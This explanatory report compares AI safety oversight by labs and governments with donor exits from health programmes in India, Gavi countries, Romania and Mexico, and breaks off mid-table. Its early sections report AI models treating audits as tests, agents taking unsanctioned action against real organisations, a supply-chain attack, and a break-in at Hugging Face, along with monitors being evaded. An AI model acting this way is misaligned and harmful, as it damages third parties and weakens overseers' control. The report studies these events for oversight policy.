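# Transferring AI safety oversight capacity from frontier labs to public institutions

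## What AI safety oversight consists of and who can do it today

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. They write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The few companies that train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are known as frontier labs. AI safety oversight means finding out whether one of these models is safe and then acting on the answer. People may use a model to do harm, such as by breaking into a network or building a biological weapon. A model may also do harm without being instructed to while it carries out a task.

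The labs do most of this work on their own products. Since 2023 governments have set up testing bodies, notably the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a centre in the US Commerce Department now called CAISI. Independent groups such as the research organisation METR also test models. Whether public institutions could do much more, and continue without the labs' help, depends on what the work involves.

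### One model, from training to release

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners and a version called Claude Fable 5 to the general public. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra filters that block dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical document of more than 300 pages, describes how the company tested the model.

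Anthropic's staff began testing before training had finished, running evaluations on several snapshots, which are copies of the model saved during training. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Some resemble exams, while others give the model a practical task. In one, Mythos 5 received a collection of known crashes in the Firefox browser and had to turn them into working attacks. It succeeded in 88% of attempts, compared with 9% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. Other evaluations need human participants. For one biology trial, Anthropic assembled five teams of three, each with a PhD biologist, an operational expert and an experienced chatbot user. Outside specialists graded what the teams produced with the model's help.

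Testers also have to get a model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation, because a low score proves little if the model could have done better. Models refuse dangerous requests, so Anthropic used a variant without the usual safeguards for many of its biology tests. Models also stop early, so in one hacking benchmark the test software prompted Mythos 5 to keep trying whenever it gave up. On tests of whether it could slip past monitoring, Mythos 5 at first scored below its predecessor, Mythos Preview. After Anthropic's staff optimised the prompts or trained the model on successful attempts, it nearly matched Mythos Preview's unaided score.

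Elicitation also costs money. Most evaluations cap the computing power an AI agent can use on a task, and the AI Security Institute found that raising the cap changes measured capability. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute as warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

Outside organizations tested the models before launch, which the field calls pre-deployment testing. AISI had early snapshots attack three simulated computer networks, and Mythos 5 took over one of them completely in six of ten attempts. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the company. AISI also attacked the filters on Fable 5. Within a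 few hours, its staff could get answers to single questions about offensive hacking, and about two days later they could sometimes get several steps of a longer attack. AISI called these interim results from a compressed testing window, and its work was still going on when Anthropic released the model.

Somebody then has to decide what the scores mean, and the account of how Anthropic did this for Mythos 5 is less reassuring. Anthropic's older test suite no longer helped it judge whether the model could automate AI research, because Mythos 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but one task. The company relied mainly on its employees' daily experience with the model, which suggested that Mythos 5 was nowhere near replacing a senior researcher. It also used internal measures of research speed that it would not fully publish, for competitive reasons. Anthropic concluded that the model fell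 short of its danger threshold for novel biological weapons, but admitted that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

Models that recognise tests make this harder still. Anthropic found that the newer Mythos 5.2 privately treated the situation as a test, and let that shape a choice, in 43% of audit transcripts. The company offers little estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, which Cheema (2026) criticises in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

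The experts' findings on Mythos 5 went to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who makes the final decision on what a model's abilities mean for the company's risk assessment. Anthropic then decided on the two-tier release itself, as it had in April when it made the stricter decision to keep Mythos Preview off the general market.

Oversight continues after release, because models do things that nobody tested for. Later in 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. In October it published an inquiry into why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which is an attack through software that other people rely on. That summer, a system running OpenAI's models during a test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to *AI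 Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026), Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. By September Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty that such disclosures had created.

### The six parts of oversight capacity, and who holds them

To do all this, an organisation needs people, know-how, tools, access, money and authority, which together make up its oversight capacity. The labs dominate some of these more than others.

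Among public institutions, the AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best-documented staffing. It lists more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in May 2024, and several of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Less information is available about American staffing. Taylor, who helped set up the US effort in 2023, recalls a "small, excellent team" with neither the funding nor the access to work alongside the labs, and thinks the gap has not closed. Comparable headcounts for the labs' safety teams are hard to find. Still, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Egan, Michaels and Withers judge that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies, and few would dispute this.

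Know-how is harder to count, and much of it consists of knowing when to distrust a number. While testing Mythos 5, Anthropic's engineers noticed that one of their research benchmarks had been running on whatever processor was free, which distorted the timings. When they reran it using the same hardware for every run, the score of an earlier model, Opus 4.7, rose by 46%. An outsider reading the published figure had little chance of catching the problem. Governments also know things that labs don't, especially about weapons. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration since early 2024 to assess nuclear risks from its models, and Egan and colleagues argue that such work cannot happen without government expertise.

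Tools are the easiest part of oversight for outsiders to get. AISI gave away its testing framework, Inspect, in April 2024. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large-scale evaluations, and at least one government unit uses it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Tests hard enough for the newest models remain scarce, and both METR and Anthropic ran short of them with Mythos 5.

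The labs control access entirely. For Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic gave METR ten business days of API access, the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee (METR, 2026). The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic gave AISI no access before the launch, although it gave access to similar American organisations. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, according to Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) found that short and partial access is common across the industry.

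AISI has £66 million a year. According to Egan and colleagues, Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were expected to spend up to $320 billion on AI development and infrastructure in 2025, several thousand times as much. Nearly all of that goes on building and running AI, so the ratio is of little use for estimating how much the companies spend on safety.

Computing power is a fairer comparison because testers and developers need the same machines. The United States houses about 74% of the world's AI computing power, and private companies own almost 94% of that, or roughly 70% of the world total. AISI has priority access to public machines worth over £1.5 billion. This is a lot for a testing body and probably enough for serious work on cyber or biology, though testing costs more as agents run for longer.

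Governments ought to be strongest in authority, and in a crude sense they are. In June 2026 the US government imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that in effect barred foreign users from both. Governments' routine powers over testing are much weaker. Pre-release testing in Britain is voluntary. Westminster Brief records that in May 2026 the MP Anneliese Dodds asked in the House of Commons whether that should change, pointing out that AISI's analysis had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary (2025), companies that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or the company cannot find evaluators after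 reasonable efforts.

### The case for moving capacity out of the labs

Anthropic tests its own models, and one of its executives decides what the results mean. The company may well do this conscientiously. METR's findings on Mythos 5 were consistent with Anthropic's, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the company's later decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher biology threshold. But Mowshowitz, a commentator who has worked through many of these documents, could not find what higher score would have crossed it. A company that has not set that score in advance can always conclude that the latest result falls short, and it has a commercial incentive to do so when it has a product to release.

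Outsiders also cannot properly check the reasoning. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but everyone else still has to take the conclusions on trust. Bodies with less access have only the documents to work from. For example, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a Norwegian research centre, assessed how verifiable the company's reporting was but did not test the model.

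A second tester can also change how safe a system appears. By early June, hackers had made about 100,000 attempts in a public contest to defeat filters much like Fable 5's, and none had found a universal method. AISI got something useful in a few hours. The two results are compatible because the contest counted only complete tasks, which AISI could not yet extract reliably. But the contest results alone would have been more reassuring.

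Oversight capacity can also disappear when a company changes its mind. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google promised to report publicly on what its systems could do. When it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, it took three weeks to publish a brief summary and more than a month to publish a fuller safety evaluation, as Egan and colleagues recount, and 60 British parliamentarians protested. AISI's exclusion from testing Mythos 5.1 is a stronger example. That break seems to have been short, since the system card for Mythos 5.2 in November again has a section on AISI's testing. But because the system is voluntary, AISI could not have insisted on testing either model.

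### The case against

The best objection to outside oversight is that labs know their models better. Anthropic's strongest evidence about Mythos 5 as a researcher came from its own staff using it for real work, and ten days of outside access cannot reproduce that. AISI acknowledged that it had to adapt its methods substantially for the Fable 5 tests. Better access would narrow this gap, though probably not close it. Outsiders with access can evidently find real weaknesses. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic managed, with modest effort, to disable or fool the software that monitors the company's AI agents, though METR said the monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

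Governments are also slow. Taylor's team worked under a mandate written for models far weaker than those it would soon face. Egan and colleagues, who want a stronger public role, warn that heavy-handed rules based on speculative risks could hold back American companies but not their foreign rivals. These objections apply mostly to regulation and less to testing, where AISI has shown that a government body can produce findings within days.

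The fear that governments will politicise results is harder to assess. The June export restrictions applied to foreigners, AISI's exclusion in September prompted talk of American protectionism, and the US testing centre has already been renamed twice. These events suggest that any public tester will face political pressure, but none of them shows a government altering a test result.

A less familiar objection is that every additional organisation that runs dangerous tests is another place where a test can go wrong. AISI's own incident is an example, since a well-funded public body lost control of agents it was testing. The labs can hardly claim a better record, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed test systems that hacked third parties.

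### What a handover would mean

Most of these objections apply to replacing the labs' own testing, but the aim is to add a second, independent capacity alongside it. Public institutions could then reach their own conclusions about a model and act on them when they disagree with the lab. Labs would have to keep their safety teams, since only labs can test a model throughout its training.

A handover is the planned transfer of a function from the body that built it to another that will run it. The term fits AI safety oversight imperfectly, because the lab keeps doing the work itself while giving someone else enough skill, software and access to do the same work separately.

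In a hollow handover, the recipient gets the title and the duties but cannot do the work without the original holder. For example, a government office might be legally required to assess every frontier model before release, but run the lab's test scripts on the lab's machines and ask the lab's engineers to explain odd scores. The office would publish its assessments on time, and they might even be correct, but it could not produce one against the lab's wishes.

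## Donor exits that preserved what they had built

It is often hard to tell whether a handover has transferred real capacity until the original holder has left. AI safety oversight is too young to have many such cases, but foreign aid has decades of them. A donor pays for a health programme in a poorer country, often runs it too, and eventually withdraws its money and technical help. Aid agencies call this a donor exit, transition or graduation.

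Avahan, an HIV prevention programme in India, and Gavi, which funds vaccines in low-income countries, planned their exits years ahead, unlike the US, which abruptly ended much of its aid in 2025. Services mostly held up afterwards in both planned exits, although researchers measured only some of them, and Avahan's for only about six months.

### Avahan before the handover

The Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation started Avahan in 2003 to prevent HIV among the people in India most exposed to it. The programme covered about 200,000 female sex workers, 80,000 men who have sex with men and transgender people, and 20,000 people who injected drugs, in more than 600 towns. The foundation paid a large charity in each state, the "state lead partner", which hired and supervised small local organisations. Those organisations recruited peer educators, mostly from the groups they served, who handed out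 condoms, sent people to clinics and stepped in when the police harassed someone.

None of this ran through the government, which helped Avahan grow quickly. But by 2009 the government had about 1,200 similar local programmes, and it used its own pay scales, forms and suppliers. Handing over Avahan meant moving about 200 local programmes into the government's system.

*Transitioning a Large Scale HIV/AIDS Prevention Program to Local Stakeholders* (Bennett, Singh and colleagues, 2015), the main evaluation of Avahan, reports that much the same local organisations continued the work after the handover, under contract to the government. The government took over the contracts, funding, supplies and supervision, while most of the skill stayed in those organisations. Avahan is therefore good evidence about transferring management and funding, but much weaker evidence about transferring expertise.

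### What went wrong in 2009

Foundation staff were discussing a handover by 2005 and signed a first memorandum with the government in 2006. A clear timetable came only in 2009, the year the first 10% of the local programmes had to move.

Those programmes had one to three months to prepare. The planners aligned budgets and staffing with government rules and gave little thought to the rest. *Management practices to support donor transition* (Bennett, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2015) quotes a government official in Karnataka who later recalled that "we all felt that the programme could just be taken over". The handover date was April, but government contracts often arrived months later, and until then the local organisations struggled to get cash and condoms.

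Nobody had agreed what the lead partners should do after the handover. In some places both they and the state officials intervened, which confused the local staff. In one state the officials asked the lead partner to stop working with the programmes. The two sides already had little trust in each other. The government had evaluated the programmes before taking them over, and some of the reports were unflattering. An official in Maharashtra had been displeased to hear staff joke that the handover was like an arranged marriage.

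The change was also poorly communicated. *From me to HIV* (Rodríguez, Tripathi and colleagues, 2015), based on interviews with the people Avahan served, reports that some peer educators in Karnataka realised the programme had a new owner only when there was no longer any food or drink to offer visitors.

### What changed in 2011 and 2012

Avahan then waited two years before transferring the next 20% of programmes in 2011, which had been preparing for six months on average. Each lead partner now had a dedicated transition manager, as did the foundation at national level, and there was a budget for the work. In Karnataka and Maharashtra, the programmes built up buffer stocks of condoms and medicines, and sometimes cash, to cover weeks when government supplies might not arrive. The lead partners and state governments also signed agreements before the handover on what help would continue after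 it.

The remaining 70% moved in 2012 after an average of nine months' preparation. By then Avahan had set out its methods in a "common minimum programme", which Bennett and colleagues describe in detail. A year before the handover, the lead partner and state officials agreed a step-by-step plan and criteria for choosing which programmes would go. The programmes began adopting government budgets and staffing rules at about the same time, and government reporting forms over the following months. Three to six months before the handover, the lead partner ran a mock assessment of each candidate, and then both sides visited together to make the final selection. Staff were trained six, three and one months before the handover. The support agreement came last, one or two months before, with a stated budget and deliverables. After the handover, the lead partner was to make monthly visits with the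 government's technical unit.

The joint visits seem the most useful item on that list. In 2009 the government's evaluations had added to the mistrust between the two sides. By 2012 the lead partner was rehearsing the assessment and then carrying it out with the officials, so a bad result was less likely to surprise or offend.

Staff bore much of the burden of aligning with government rules. Government pay was usually lower. One lead partner in Maharashtra cut salaries to government levels in March 2010, two years before its programmes moved, so Avahan would still have been there to deal with an exodus. Fewer people left than the partner had feared. In Tamil Nadu, the lead partner persuaded the state to pay experienced staff more. New literacy requirements were harder to relax. Rodríguez and colleagues found that outreach workers had been demoted to peer educators because they lacked the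 schooling that government rules required.

The government also capped most local programmes at 1,500 people and preferred each to serve a single group, so 136 programmes became more than 200. After one split in Karnataka, the new organisation for men and transgender people could not manage its own money, which had to pass through the sex workers' organisation. This caused friction, and the men and transgender people felt resentful and unwelcome. The weakness had presumably existed for years but gone unnoticed because the stronger group did the accounts.

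The share of managers who agreed that their transition had gone smoothly rose from 79% in 2011 to 93% in 2012. Some people involved still thought that the last round was too big and that Avahan should have moved more programmes in 2011. The 2009 failure may even have helped, because by going ahead in poor conditions the foundation convinced its partners that it would keep to its dates. Most of them would have found it easier to carry on as before.

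### What the evaluation measured

A team from Johns Hopkins University and Amaltas Consulting in New Delhi studied the handover while it was happening, whereas most research on donor exits in poorer countries is done afterwards. The team surveyed 80 local programmes just before they moved: all 27 that were handed over in 2011 and 53 of the 155 that were handed over in 2012. About a year after the handover they surveyed 70, having lost some to mergers, splits and delays. They also carried out 15 case studies, with 83 interviews and 45 group discussions. They started too late to survey the 2009 programmes, so what is known about that round comes from four of the case studies.

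The main services held steady from the year before the handover through the six months after it, apart from a small dip in peer educators' contacts in the first month. Peer educators contacted roughly 74% of the people in their area each month, and the programmes gave out about 38 condoms per person.

About 70% of managers said that the programme as a whole was significantly different. They liked many of the differences, including closer supervision, clearer guidelines and more use of data, but disliked the changes in funding. Budgets fell in 63% of programmes. More than half had cash-flow problems at least sometimes, and about 30% ran out of condoms or medicines within a few months. Avahan had let managers respond to local needs, while the government made it hard to move money between budget lines or carry it into the next period. Among managers who noticed a change in flexibility or in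 how promptly funds arrived, none said it was an improvement.

The people who used the programmes were less happy than the managers. Many missed the general health care that Avahan had offered them and their children, and the dances, meals and celebrations at the drop-in centres. Transgender people in particular disliked having to use public clinics, where they stood out. But many sex workers said that government clinics now treated them with more respect, and people in three of the four states studied reported less harassment by the police.

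Men and transgender people at one Karnataka programme told Rodríguez and colleagues that the government condoms smelled and broke, even when they wore three at once. This is a problem for the headline result. The evaluation counted condoms handed out, so a programme that switched to condoms nobody wanted to use would have scored as well as before. We can't tell from one group's complaint how common this was.

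### The readiness scale

The evaluators also wanted to know whether good preparation before a handover leads to better service after it. In *The Avahan Transition*, Ozawa, Singh and colleagues (2016) built a scale of transition readiness from what they had learned in the first survey. They started with 21 questions about capacity, alignment with government rules, and communication, and scored each answer 0, 1 or 2. They dropped six questions that had little relation to the overall score, which left 15 questions and a maximum of 30 points. The programmes scored between 16 and 29, with an average of 24. Four of the questions, slightly simplified, show what the scale rewarded.

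| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the organisation have a link with government HIV testing centres? | No link | It refers most cases | Most people it refers receive the service | 1.61 |
| Does its budget follow government guidelines? | Still the Avahan budget | Some changes | Follows the guidelines | 1.88 |
| Do staff know about the transition? | Not informed | Discussed with them | Plans include their suggestions | 1.71 |
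| Does it get medicines for sexually transmitted infections through government channels? | Still the Avahan supply chain | Some changes | Government channels | 0.96 |

Better-prepared programmes provided more service afterwards. For each extra point on the scale, the share of people contacted each month was about 2.5 percentage points higher, with about two more condoms per person. Both results were statistically significant, though the first is based on only 55 programmes and the second on 64.

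Programmes lost points on the scale's medicines question if they were still using up buffer stocks, which were among the better precautions anyone took. The scale also scored programmes on how many people they were already contacting regularly, which is very close to the outcome it was supposed to predict. Nearly every programme got full marks on that question, and readiness also predicted the change in service from before the handover to after it, so the overlap probably explains only a little of the result. Still, the overlap is a reason to treat the scale as a useful checklist for finding weak programmes early, roughly as Ozawa and colleagues recommend, rather than as a precise instrument.

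They also built a scale for institutionalization, meaning how far Avahan's own practices had become routine under the new owner. Its 12 questions covered, for example, whether a committee of community members still oversaw the programme, whether peer educators still used Avahan's picture-based planning maps, and whether the state allowed any flexibility on budgets. Their more surprising result was that readiness did not predict institutionalization, and institutionalization did not predict sustained service.

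The study is too small to show that a recipient can discard the donor's methods without harm. Institutionalization had a larger estimated effect than readiness on contacts with peer educators, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. For condoms, there was almost no sign of an effect. The two scales also conflict to some extent, because preparing well for a new owner often meant that a programme stopped working like Avahan. A programme gained readiness points by adopting the government's budget and supply chain, then lost institutionalization points if those systems delivered money and condoms late.

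The safer conclusion is that services can continue for a while under quite different management. It is harder to tell how long, because the outcome figures stop about six months after the handover. The support agreements lasted twelve months, so the lead partners were still helping when the evaluators measured the results. The foundation then paid for three more years of limited support to community groups, the part of Avahan that the government was least equipped to run.

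The evaluation also had no comparison group. The Indian government took little interest in it, so the team could not get the national or state figures needed to compare Avahan's programmes with the others. And India was an unusually good recipient because it had committed to quadrupling its own HIV spending, had a capable bureaucracy and was already running the same kind of programme. A donor who follows Avahan's timetable with a poorer or less willing government should expect a more difficult handover.

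### How Gavi raises a country's share

Avahan's partners negotiated their handover state by state. Gavi, a public-private partnership founded in 2000, applies the same rules to dozens of countries and uses each country's income to determine when it must leave.

Under Gavi's 2026 rules, a country qualifies for support if its national income per person is no more than $2,300 a year. In the first stage, which covers the poorest countries, the government pays 20 cents a dose for most vaccines. Once income passes the World Bank's threshold for a low-income country, the government pays a percentage of each vaccine's price instead. That percentage rises by 15% a year, up to a ceiling of 80%, so a country paying 20% of the price one year pays 23% the next. Gavi's *What is co-financing?* describes the last stage, called accelerated transition. This stage begins when average income over three years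 has passed the eligibility threshold and the country is already paying at least 35%. The country's share then rises to 100% over eight years, and Gavi's financial support ends.

Under Gavi's *Co-financing Policy* (2026), the version that takes effect in January 2027, a country that misses its payment for the year is in default and cannot get approval for new vaccines. If the default lasts more than a year, Gavi suspends support for the vaccine concerned until the country clears its debt, unless the board grants an exception. Countries in a war, a disaster or a severe fiscal crisis can ask for relief. Governments may not use other Gavi money to pay their share. Missed payments also give Gavi early warning that a country may struggle to take over the full cost, because a finance ministry that cannot find 40% of it is unlikely to find all of it.

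Actual payments rise more steeply than the percentages. According to Gavi (2025), Côte d'Ivoire paid $197,000 in 2009 and $2.9 million in 2022, when it entered accelerated transition. Its bill for 2025 was about $12 million. Gavi expects that to nearly triple over the final five years, to about $35 million in 2030, when the country is due to take over completely. Part of the increase comes from adding vaccines, since the country had six Gavi-supported programmes in 2022 and should have ten by 2030.

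Lower-income countries have mostly kept up with their payments so far, and together they contributed a record $302 million towards Gavi-supported vaccines for 2025. Gavi lets former recipients keep buying vaccines through UNICEF, and several manufacturers have promised them prices close to Gavi's for a limited time.

### Countries that left Gavi

To judge whether an exit did any damage, researchers need to estimate what would have happened if the support had continued. Comparing vaccination rates before and after the exit isn't enough, because rates change for many reasons. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, lowered them both in countries that had left Gavi and in countries that hadn't.

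A synthetic control is one way to make that estimate. The researcher weights countries that still receive support so that their average, the synthetic country, closely follows the departing country's record before its exit. The gap between the real country and the synthetic one after the exit is the estimated effect of leaving. To see whether a gap that large could arise by chance, the researcher repeats the exercise for countries that never left.

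*Evaluating Country Performance After Transitioning From Gavi Assistance* (Kolesar, Spruk and Tsheten, 2023) examines eight countries using data from 2000 to 2020. It looks at the share of one-year-olds who had received three doses of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine (DTP), the share who had received a first measles dose, and deaths among children aged one month to five years.

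| Country | Support ended | Vaccination against prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2005 | Better | Almost every child had three DTP doses by 2010 |
| Turkmenistan | 2005 | Better, with doubts | Measles coverage stayed close to universal |
| Guyana | 2017 | Better | Measles coverage stayed high |
| Albania | 2014 | About as predicted | DTP did better than predicted, while measles slipped as predicted |
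| Bhutan | 2015 | About as predicted | Coverage varied and fell somewhat |
| Georgia | 2017 | About as predicted | Coverage varied and fell somewhat |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 2011 | Worse | Measles coverage fell from 90% to 68%, about 25 points below prediction |
| Ukraine | 2008 | Worse | Coverage collapsed, then recovered, with measles still about 12 points below prediction in 2020 |

Six out of eight is a good record, although Turkmenistan's place among the successes is shaky. Kolesar and colleagues count its DTP coverage as better than predicted in one part of the paper but report a statistically significant fall in another. Turkmenistan was also the only one of the eight where child deaths fell more slowly than predicted.

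The study is weaker evidence for Gavi's staged payments than it first appears. China and Turkmenistan, two of the three best performers, left in 2005, two years before Gavi had a co-financing policy, so they never went through the process described above. Only Bhutan, Georgia and Guyana left as late as 2015, the year Gavi adopted the framework its present rules build on. In the researchers' view, the better performers all had stable political systems and effective governments.

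Local causes, as well as Gavi's departure, contributed to the two failures. Parents in Bosnia and Herzegovina were losing trust in vaccines, and the health system was short of staff and supplies. In Ukraine, a political crisis coincided with rumours that corrupt officials were buying poor-quality vaccines and with false reports blaming a measles shot for a teenager's death. The government also dropped the rule that children needed vaccinations to attend school. Vaccination rates in both countries were unstable or falling before the support ended, and Kolesar and colleagues argue that Gavi should therefore have reconsidered the end date.

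### The less favourable reading

*After Graduation, How Do Gavi-Eligible Countries Fare?*, from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, covers ten countries that left Gavi somewhat later, between 2014 and 2016 by its dating. Only Bhutan, Georgia and Guyana appear in both analyses. The paper uses a simpler method, tracking average vaccination rates over time without estimating what continued support would have achieved, and makes no claim about causes.

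Average coverage for established vaccines barely changed, slipping from 94% to 93%. Coverage for newer vaccines had been catching up, with the gap narrowing from 5.6 percentage points to 2.4 by 2012, but by 2017 the gap had widened again to 4.5, where it stayed through the pandemic. Honduras and Bolivia did much worse than the average. Overall coverage in Honduras fell by 20 points after the exit, and Bolivia's decline was similar. Both declines started before 2020, so the pandemic cannot fully explain either.

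The two analyses conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Kolesar and colleagues studied DTP and measles vaccines, which most countries were giving long before Gavi existed. They considered including the newer pneumococcal vaccine, but the data had too many gaps. Newer vaccines are a large part of what Gavi added, so their coverage is a better measure of whether a country has kept what Gavi helped it build. The Center for Global Development's evidence is therefore more relevant to that question, though its method is cruder.

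The choice of countries also affected the synthetic control study's results. The study left out Honduras because Gavi was still sending it money after its official exit, including more than $3.3 million in 2016. Leaving it out was sensible for isolating the effect of a complete exit, but it removed one of the worst declines from the results, in a country Gavi had funded for longer than planned.

Gavi's own reviews fall between the two. An evaluation that Gavi commissioned found that every country that had left was still delivering the routine vaccines Gavi had helped introduce, but that coverage had dropped in some of the countries that left later, which had weaker health systems. An audit of Gavi's transition processes was more critical of the planning and found that Gavi's guidance to countries was neither sufficient nor timely.

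Gavi has since given countries more time. In 2023 it lengthened the final stage from five years to eight, and its board made an exception for 2026 by raising the income threshold to reduce the risk of failed exits. As a result, Angola and Timor-Leste, which had left in 2018, qualified for Gavi support again. Under the rules, countries that return pay 80% of the cost of vaccines they had been funding in full, rather than going back to 20 cents a dose for everything.

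## Donor exits that collapsed

Avahan's and Gavi's partners mostly had years to prepare. Romania, Mexico and the countries that relied on American HIV money had much less time, and large parts of their programmes failed soon after the donor left. Most people already on HIV treatment kept getting their drugs, but needle exchanges, outreach teams and the surveys that track infection shrank or closed.

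### Romania and the 53% figure

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, together with the UN drugs office, paid for needle exchanges in Romania, which give people clean syringes so they don't share used ones. The Global Fund ended its HIV support in June 2010 because the country had grown richer and had little HIV. The UN money stopped the same year, and nobody had a plan to replace either.

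*Navigating US global health aid cuts* (Bharali, Yamey and Ogbuoji, 2025) says the Global Fund's departure caused HIV infection among people who inject drugs in Bucharest to surge from 1.1% of the group in 2009 to 53% in 2013. *Donor transitions from HIV programs* (Flanagan, Rees and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study from the same research centre, adds figures of 6.9% for 2012 and 21% for 2014. IDPC's *The impact of transition from Global Fund Support to governmental funding* (2016), a drug policy network's summary of a case study, gives the same series.

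These four figures almost certainly come from different samples. HIV infection is lifelong, so prevalence in a single group could fall from 53% to 21% in a year only if a great many infected people died or left, or a great many uninfected people joined.

The first and third figures come from two surveys in Bucharest. *HIV/AIDS among injecting drug users in Romania* (Botescu, Abagiu and colleagues), a November 2012 report by Romanian officials, doctors and a charity worker, takes the 1.1% from the 2010 round of a survey of people who inject drugs. In the 2012 round, 52.5% of 417 people had HIV, according to a crude, unpublished result. A year later, the EU's disease control and drugs agencies (ECDC and EMCDDA) met Romanian experts. The agencies' report, *Roundtable on the HIV situation among people who inject drugs in Romania*, gives 53.3% for the same 417 people. The rise therefore took about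 two years instead of four, and "2013" is probably just the year the final figure circulated.

In both surveys, participants recruited other injectors they knew. This is a good way to reach people who avoid officials, but the raw percentage can be too high if participants recruit within a group of friends who share needles. Romania also recorded HIV among people entering drug treatment, which gives a steadier series.

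| Year | HIV in the Bucharest survey | HIV among people entering drug treatment | Free syringes per injector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | – | 1.1% | – |
| 2009 | – | 3.3% | 97 |
| 2010 | 1.1% | 4.2% | 55 |
| 2011 | – | 11.6% | 46 |
| 2012 | 53.3% | 24.9% (Bucharest only) | 52 |

RESULTS's *Leaving no one behind* (2017) gives a third account, in which prevalence rose from 3.3% in 2009 to 27.5% in 2013. Its starting figure matches that of the treatment series, which would explain why its final figure is so much lower.

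The outbreak was real. New HIV diagnoses among injectors rose from about ten in 2010 to 255 in 2012. More testing can't explain the early part of that rise, because public clinics tested only 49 injectors for HIV in 2011, down from 626 in 2007. By 2012, between a quarter and a half of Bucharest's injectors probably had HIV.

### More injections and fewer syringes

It is harder to say how much of this the Global Fund's exit caused, because the drugs people injected changed at almost the same time. In 2009, 97% of surveyed injectors mainly used heroin. By 2012, 38% did, and 49% mainly injected new synthetic stimulants, which Romanian shops had sold legally as "legal highs". Stimulant users injected six to ten times a day, compared with three to five times for heroin users.

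By a rough calculation, the lost syringes and the extra injections mattered about equally for someone who switched from heroin to stimulants. A person who injects heroin four times a day needs about 1,460 syringes a year. In 2009, even with the Global Fund's money, the exchanges supplied only 97 per injector, enough for about 7% of injections. A person who injects stimulants eight times a day needs about 2,920, and by 2011 the exchanges supplied 46, enough for less than 2%. Many injectors never switched, so the lost syringes probably mattered somewhat more across the whole group. The calculation leaves out syringes that people bought for themselves.

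Evidence from other places suggests that either change can be enough. Tel Aviv had needle exchange staff and no comparable donor exit, but it still had an HIV outbreak when drug use shifted, according to aidsmap's *Tel Aviv and Bucharest signal warnings of new HIV epidemics*. Greece did not depend on the Global Fund either, but HIV diagnoses among its injectors rose from 22 in 2010 to 245 in 2011. *Update on HIV in Western Europe* (Nakagawa, Phillips and Lundgren, 2014) reports that Greece blamed a shortage of needle exchanges and long waits for heroin-substitution treatment. For Romania, it cites both the new drugs and the loss of international funding.

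The timing suggests that the exit was not the only cause of the outbreak. HIV among people entering treatment was already rising in 2009, although that year's figure rests on 11 positive results out of 329. Hepatitis C, which spreads more easily than HIV through shared needles, had been high since 2007. European agencies that assessed the outbreak in November 2011 noted that it coincided with low or shrinking services but concluded, as IDPC (2012) reported, that "any causal association is difficult to prove."

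That still seems right, and "caused" is too strong a word for what the Global Fund did. But its exit removed half the free syringes at the same time that many people began to inject twice as often. The number of charities running exchanges also fell from six in 2009 to two in 2012, which left hardly anyone to respond when the infections appeared.

A national programme approved in 2008 earmarked Romanian government money for charities that served drug users, but the law did not let the state award them grants, so the programme never started. Romania also had four health ministers in two years and temporarily dissolved its anti-drug agency. An EU grant paid for most of the syringes that kept the service going in 2012. In 2016 the Romanian state spent €70 million on HIV treatment and €500,000 on prevention, according to Flanagan and colleagues.

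### A needle exchange in Tijuana

The Global Fund had planned to spend $67 million in Mexico between 2011 and 2015, mostly on HIV prevention. In 2012 it decided to stop funding members of the G20 group of large economies, so Mexico got $12 million for one last year instead of the $41 million it had expected for three.

*Evaluating the impact of global fund withdrawal on needle and syringe provision* (Cepeda, Burgos and colleagues, 2019) examines the activity logs and receipts of one needle exchange near Tijuana's red-light district. It compares the exchange's best month under the Global Fund with an average month two years after the funding ended.

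| | May 2012 | Average month, 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Kits handed out | 932 | 2,140 |
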